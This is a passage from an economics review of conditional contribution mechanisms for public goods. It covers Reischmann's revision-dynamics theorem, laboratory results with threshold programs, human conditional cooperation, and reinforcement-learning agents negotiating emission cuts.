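The proposal formally treats all countries alike, but according to the paper they would still be unequal in two ways. A country with a fast legislature can set the terms for the rest, and one that already cuts its emissions unconditionally has less left to offer. The scheme also depends on laws that governments obey. Where those laws are not binding, countries would need monitoring and sanctions, as they do under any treaty.

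## Which outcomes do people and learning programs reach?

With five players and a marginal return of 0.4, threshold programs allow 17 all-or-nothing equilibrium outcomes. Equilibrium analysis doesn't predict which of them a group will reach. But if the group plays repeatedly, players can change their programs after seeing what happened, and some of these outcomes are more likely to last than others.

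### How players revise their quorums

Reischmann models a group that uses his counting rule round after round. He starts by assuming that a player switches only to a quorum that would leave her no worse off if the others kept theirs, which economists call a better response. He does so because Healy (2006) found in an experiment that this assumption describes behaviour in repeated public goods games well.

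This assumption alone predicts nothing. As long as the others keep their quorums, a player's choice can lead to only two outcomes, so she is indifferent between most of her options. Suppose all five players have a quorum of five and contribute. Each can lower her quorum to three without reducing her payoff. Once they have all done so, any one of them can raise her payoff from 2.0 to 2.6 by no longer contributing. If three of them do this in the same round, nobody contributes. Through such changes, the group can reach every possible combination of quorums.

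Reischmann therefore also assumes that players avoid exploitable quorums, which could leave them contributing for a lower payoff than they get now. When all five contribute, a player then never lowers her quorum below five, and the drift cannot start. With both conditions, the group stops changing in three situations:

- **Five contributors with a quorum of five.** A lower quorum would be exploitable, and a player who refuses to contribute stops everyone else.
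- **Four contributors with a quorum of four.** The free rider gets 2.6, more than any contributor can get, so she never offers to contribute.
- **Three contributors with a quorum of three.** Each free rider gets 2.2. She could offer to join if everyone else contributes, but she would then get only 2.0.

In general, an outcome can last under this process if and only if it is Pareto efficient and gives everyone who values the good strictly more than the baseline (Reischmann, Theorem 3.7). In the group of five, this excludes only one of the 17 equilibrium outcomes, zero contribution.

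The first half of the proof shows that the group never leaves such an outcome. Contributors avoid lowering their quorums, and they cannot raise them without ending all contributions. Free riders could make a new outcome possible by offering to contribute. But the current outcome is efficient, so any new outcome would make somebody worse off, and that person would have to be one of the new contributors. She doesn't offer to contribute, because her offer would be exploitable.

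The second half shows how a group leaves any other outcome. If nobody contributes, a player loses nothing by submitting a quorum of three or more, so eventually enough players will happen to submit compatible quorums. A group can also leave an outcome that is inefficient but better than no contributions. With a marginal return of 0.6, for example, three contributors get 1.8 each and two free riders get 2.8 each. Each free rider can offer to contribute if everyone else does. The first offer changes nothing, but once both have made it, all five players contribute and get 3.0 each.

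Contributors must also earn strictly more than the baseline. With a marginal return of 0.5, two contributors get exactly 1 each, which only equals the baseline. Either can withdraw without losing anything, so eventually one does.

The theorem doesn't give the probability of each lasting outcome. Suppose, for example, that nobody contributes at first, the marginal return is 0.4, and each player always picks with equal probability among the quorums that meet both conditions. The group then settles after about five and a half rounds on average. It ends with five contributors about 63% of the time, four about 25% and three about 12%. Full contribution is the most likely result because it is the only one that can arise from a mixture of quorums of three, four and five.

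The theorem assumes that the same players keep meeting, that all of them can revise their quorums every round, and that they choose every permitted quorum with some probability. Players need to know how much they value the good, but not how much the others do. The theorem also assumes that nobody accepts a loss now for a gain later. A more patient player might withdraw from full contribution, hoping that the other four will form a group without her.

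A group that submits its programs only once has no chance to learn in this way. Reischmann suggests the group could use the mechanism five times and carry out only the round with the highest contributions. The players could also talk beforehand. When contributions are unconditional, a player can gain by promising to contribute and then keeping her unit. With conditional offers, she has no such reason to lie about her planned offer, because a failed agreement leaves her worse off too.

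### Laboratory tests with all-or-nothing contributions

*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested the counting rule with 195 subjects at Heidelberg University, most of them students. They played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, each subject had 10 points and either kept or contributed them. The marginal return was 0.6.

In some groups, each subject chose a threshold from 0 to 5, where 5 meant that she would never contribute. A computer then applied the counting rule. Subjects could see every member's thresholds from earlier rounds. In the comparison groups, subjects decided whether to contribute.

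Reischmann also varied what the subjects knew. With complete information, everybody had the same marginal return and knew it. With incomplete information, each subject had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the good and knew only her own return. About two thirds of such groups would contain at least one member with no reason to contribute.

The results below are for the last ten rounds. The contribution rates for incomplete information leave out the subjects who got nothing from the good.

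| Information | Contribution rate with thresholds | Contribution rate without | Efficient outcomes with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93% | 60% | 96% |
| Incomplete | 81% | 53% | 81% |

Contribution rates were similar at first. They then fell in the groups without thresholds, as they usually do in such experiments, but not in the groups with thresholds, where they rose under complete information. The samples were small. Under complete information, eight groups had thresholds and seven did not, and under incomplete information there were 12 of each. The differences over the last ten rounds were still statistically significant in both settings.

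With a marginal return of 0.6, an outcome is efficient when at least four of the five players contribute. Under complete information, every group reached such an outcome in each of the last four rounds. The contribution rate of 93% implies that all five contributed in roughly three quarters of the last ten rounds.

Groups with an uninterested member had a harder task because a unanimity program would never have contributed in them, and the other members did not know in advance that they needed a lower threshold. These groups contributed less than the others in the first half of the experiment but reached the same high rates from round 10 to round 19.

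Contributions dropped sharply at the end under incomplete information. Reischmann gives two explanations. Some subjects tried to free ride in groups that needed every contributor, which ended all contributions. Other groups had reached an efficient outcome but still had thresholds that one member could exploit. When more than one member tried, contributions usually collapsed.

### Did subjects behave as the theory assumes?

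The theory predicted the groups' final outcomes well. Reischmann counted a group as settled if at least four of its last five outcomes were the same. With thresholds, 14 of 20 groups settled, all on efficient outcomes. Without thresholds, eight of 19 groups settled, only four of them on efficient outcomes. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) likewise report that all stable outcomes in their experiment matched the prediction, with both complete and incomplete information.

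The theory was less accurate about individual choices. More than 90% of the thresholds subjects chose were better responses, but only 41% under complete information and 53% under incomplete information were also unexploitable. Subjects showed little sign of learning to avoid exploitable thresholds.

Reischmann does not break down the results by threshold, but these percentages suggest that many subjects asked for fewer contributors than the theory recommends. Full contribution can still be an equilibrium if some group members are strict. With a marginal return of 0.6, a defector ends up worse off if even one other player withdraws in response, so full contribution is an equilibrium if two of the five players have a threshold of 4 and the other three contribute unconditionally. With a marginal return of 0.4, the group would need three strict players. The high return in the experiment may have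 made lenient thresholds less harmful than they would be in the main example.

Earlier experiments give reason to doubt that people would do well under a strict unanimity rule. Reischmann describes two experiments by Smith (1979 and 1980) in which subjects used an auction to decide contributions, and nobody contributed unless everyone accepted the result. The auction produced more of the good than free riding would, but it did no better than the alternatives once Smith counted the cases in which somebody refused. Banks and colleagues (1988) compared mechanisms with and without a unanimity requirement and found that the requirement seemed to lower contributions overall. Reischmann's rule instead lets a group settle for four contributors if the fifth keeps refusing.

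### Tests with contributions of any size

When players can contribute any part of their endowment, they have to agree on how much each contributes as well as who contributes. Reischmann (2015), in *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision*, reports an early test with 110 subjects in groups of five. The test ran for 40 rounds, with an endowment of 20 points per round and a marginal return of 0.4, as in the main example. In seven groups, each player made two offers. In eight groups, each player made one offer, and in the other seven, players contributed without conditions.

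Average contributions did not differ significantly between the three versions. In about 24% of the rounds with conditional offers, the conditions did not fit together and nobody contributed, although the subjects had offered about as much as in other rounds. A single offer that is slightly too low can cause this.

In the second half, excluding rounds with no contributions, there was weak evidence that the groups with one offer per player contributed more than the unconditional groups, but the groups with two offers did not. Reischmann suspects that subjects found it too difficult to work out a good response to eight offers from four other people.

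In theory, groups whose players have only one offer each can get stuck at a low level of contributions, because anyone who offers more loses at first. None of the eight such groups in the experiment did, and the three that settled all settled on full contribution. In at least one group, subjects broke off an agreement to reach a better one. They took a short-term loss to do so, which players in the theory never do.

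Oechssler and colleagues later obtained better results with two offers per player. Under complete information, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, and contributions were significantly higher than without conditions. Under incomplete information, contributions were fairly high and did not fall over time, but groups without conditions did equally well. Groups with one offer per player contributed less than groups with two in the early rounds, but about as much later. The second offer may therefore help groups reach high contributions sooner, but it does not seem necessary in the long run.

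Reischmann suggests several ways to help groups coordinate. One is to let players make offers in turn, so that later players can see which conditions they have to meet. In his example, the first player offers a quarter of her endowment, the second offers half and the last three offer everything. If each has one unit, the payoffs are 2.25 for the first player, 2.0 for the second and 1.5 for each of the others. This outcome is efficient, but the players who move first get most of the benefit. The first player still contributes because, if she offered nothing, the second would also offer nothing, the third would offer only half a unit, and her own payoff would fall to 2.0.

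Another way is to show each player only one condition from each of the others, as Oechssler's newer version does. Oechssler warns that the process may still be slow in some games. He suggests that when each contribution is a single amount, the coordinator could speed it up by always picking the highest possible total instead of choosing at random.

Oechssler also cites an experiment by Casari, Ordaz Cuevas and Tavoni (2025) in which the mechanism worked in groups of up to 15 people. Outside the laboratory, he and Georg Weizsäcker used a related rule in Your Contribution Squared, a campaign to raise money for Ukraine. Each participant named a number X and promised to donate X euros if at least X people promised at least that much. If 100 people each promise 100 euros, the campaign raises 100 squared, or 10,000 euros. It raised more than 60,000 euros, but it had no comparison group of donors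 who gave without conditions.

A common minimum avoids incompatible offers. If five players propose 20, 20, 20, 20 and 19 points, everyone contributes 19. Schmidt and Ockenfels concluded that focusing on one common commitment can promote cooperation. But this requires a rule that binds everyone to the lowest proposal, whereas conditional offers let each player set her own terms.

### People who match without a program

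Many people give more when others do, even if nothing binds them to. *Cooperation preferences and framing effects* uses a method that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) developed to measure this preference. Each participant chooses an unconditional contribution and fills in a table showing how much she would contribute for each average contribution by the other members of her group. The experimenter then draws one participant at random, who contributes the amount her table lists for the average of the others' unconditional contributions.

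Participants therefore have a reason to fill in the table truthfully. Those whose tables show more cooperation also tend to contribute more when they later play repeated games.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard point out that the experimenter never plays these program-like tables against one another. Only one participant's table applies at a time, so the conditions cannot be circular. If all the tables applied at once, a group of people who match the average exactly would have many consistent outcomes, from zero to full contribution.

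Some evidence suggests that people follow rules similar to those studied in this field. Kurzban (2001) let players watch contributions change in real time. Most were willing to contribute as much as the lowest contributor or slightly more, which is close to minimum matching. In another of Kurzban's experiments, contributions could rise when players were able to commit themselves.

*Cycles of Conditional Cooperation in a Real-Time Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* also uses a real-time game, in which players contribute in steps and can respond to one another. This allows forms of conditional cooperation that other experimental designs do not capture. People who match others' contributions seem to do so only when it benefits the group as a whole.

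People who prefer to match others can respond only to contributions they have already seen or expect, while a binding program responds to contributions in the same round. Suppose four of the five players match the average contribution of the others in the previous round. Everyone has been contributing 1, and then the fifth player stops contributing.

| Round after she stops | Contribution of each of the other four | Free rider's payoff | Free rider's total so far | Total if she had kept contributing |
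|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.20 | 4.80 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1.90 | 6.70 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 1.68 | 8.38 | 8.00 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 1.51 | 9.88 | 10.00 |

The free rider is ahead for four rounds, while the others' contributions fall by a quarter each round. If the four had submitted the same rule as a program, their contributions would have dropped to zero in the first round and she would have received only 1.0. The delay in the others' response also helps to explain why contributions decline in experiments without conditional offers. Reischmann attributes the decline to conditional cooperation combined with better responses.

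Another difference is that a program does not require its player to care about fairness. Reischmann's theorem assumes that players care only about their own payoffs, but this may not have been true of his subjects. As he notes, people who like to match others are more likely to make conditional offers instead of free riding. The high contributions in his experiment may therefore result partly from the subjects' preferences as well as from the mechanism, and groups of purely selfish players might do worse.

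### Learning programs

Simulations can test selfish players, because the programmer decides what the players try to maximise. Heitzig and colleagues report that in a three-player game with rising costs, simulated players who responded to one another in a simple way reached the core. The researchers expected programs trained by reinforcement learning, which adjust their behaviour by trial and error to increase a reward, to reach such outcomes even more reliably.

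To test this, Heitzig and colleagues trained neural networks to play a similar game with conditional commitments. Each network controlled a country and submitted a few steps, such as "cut at least this much if the others cut at least that much." The countries did significantly better than without negotiations, but they did not reach a strong equilibrium, so some groups of countries could still have gained by changing their commitments together. The researchers suspect that the learning algorithm, which the organisers of a competition had supplied, was not capable enough.

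Some of the networks also cut emissions by more than was good for them. While learning, they tried additional offers at random. The mechanism selects the largest contributions that meet everyone's conditions, so an additional offer could raise the cuts but never lower them. In the earlier example with two countries, both are as badly off when they cut 90% of their emissions as when they make no commitment.

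Heitzig and colleagues therefore tried a version in which countries rank their offers. An additional offer can then bring the cuts back down as well, if the countries give it priority. They also tried two other changes to the mechanism and temporarily adjusted the rewards during training. These steps tended to raise the cuts the countries settled on. In the linear public goods game, this kind of overshooting cannot reduce the group's total payoff, because every additional unit contributed increases it.

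The language models in the experiment by Kundu and colleagues received similarity scores and then chose whether to cooperate. They did not submit programs, so the results do not show which thresholds such models would set.
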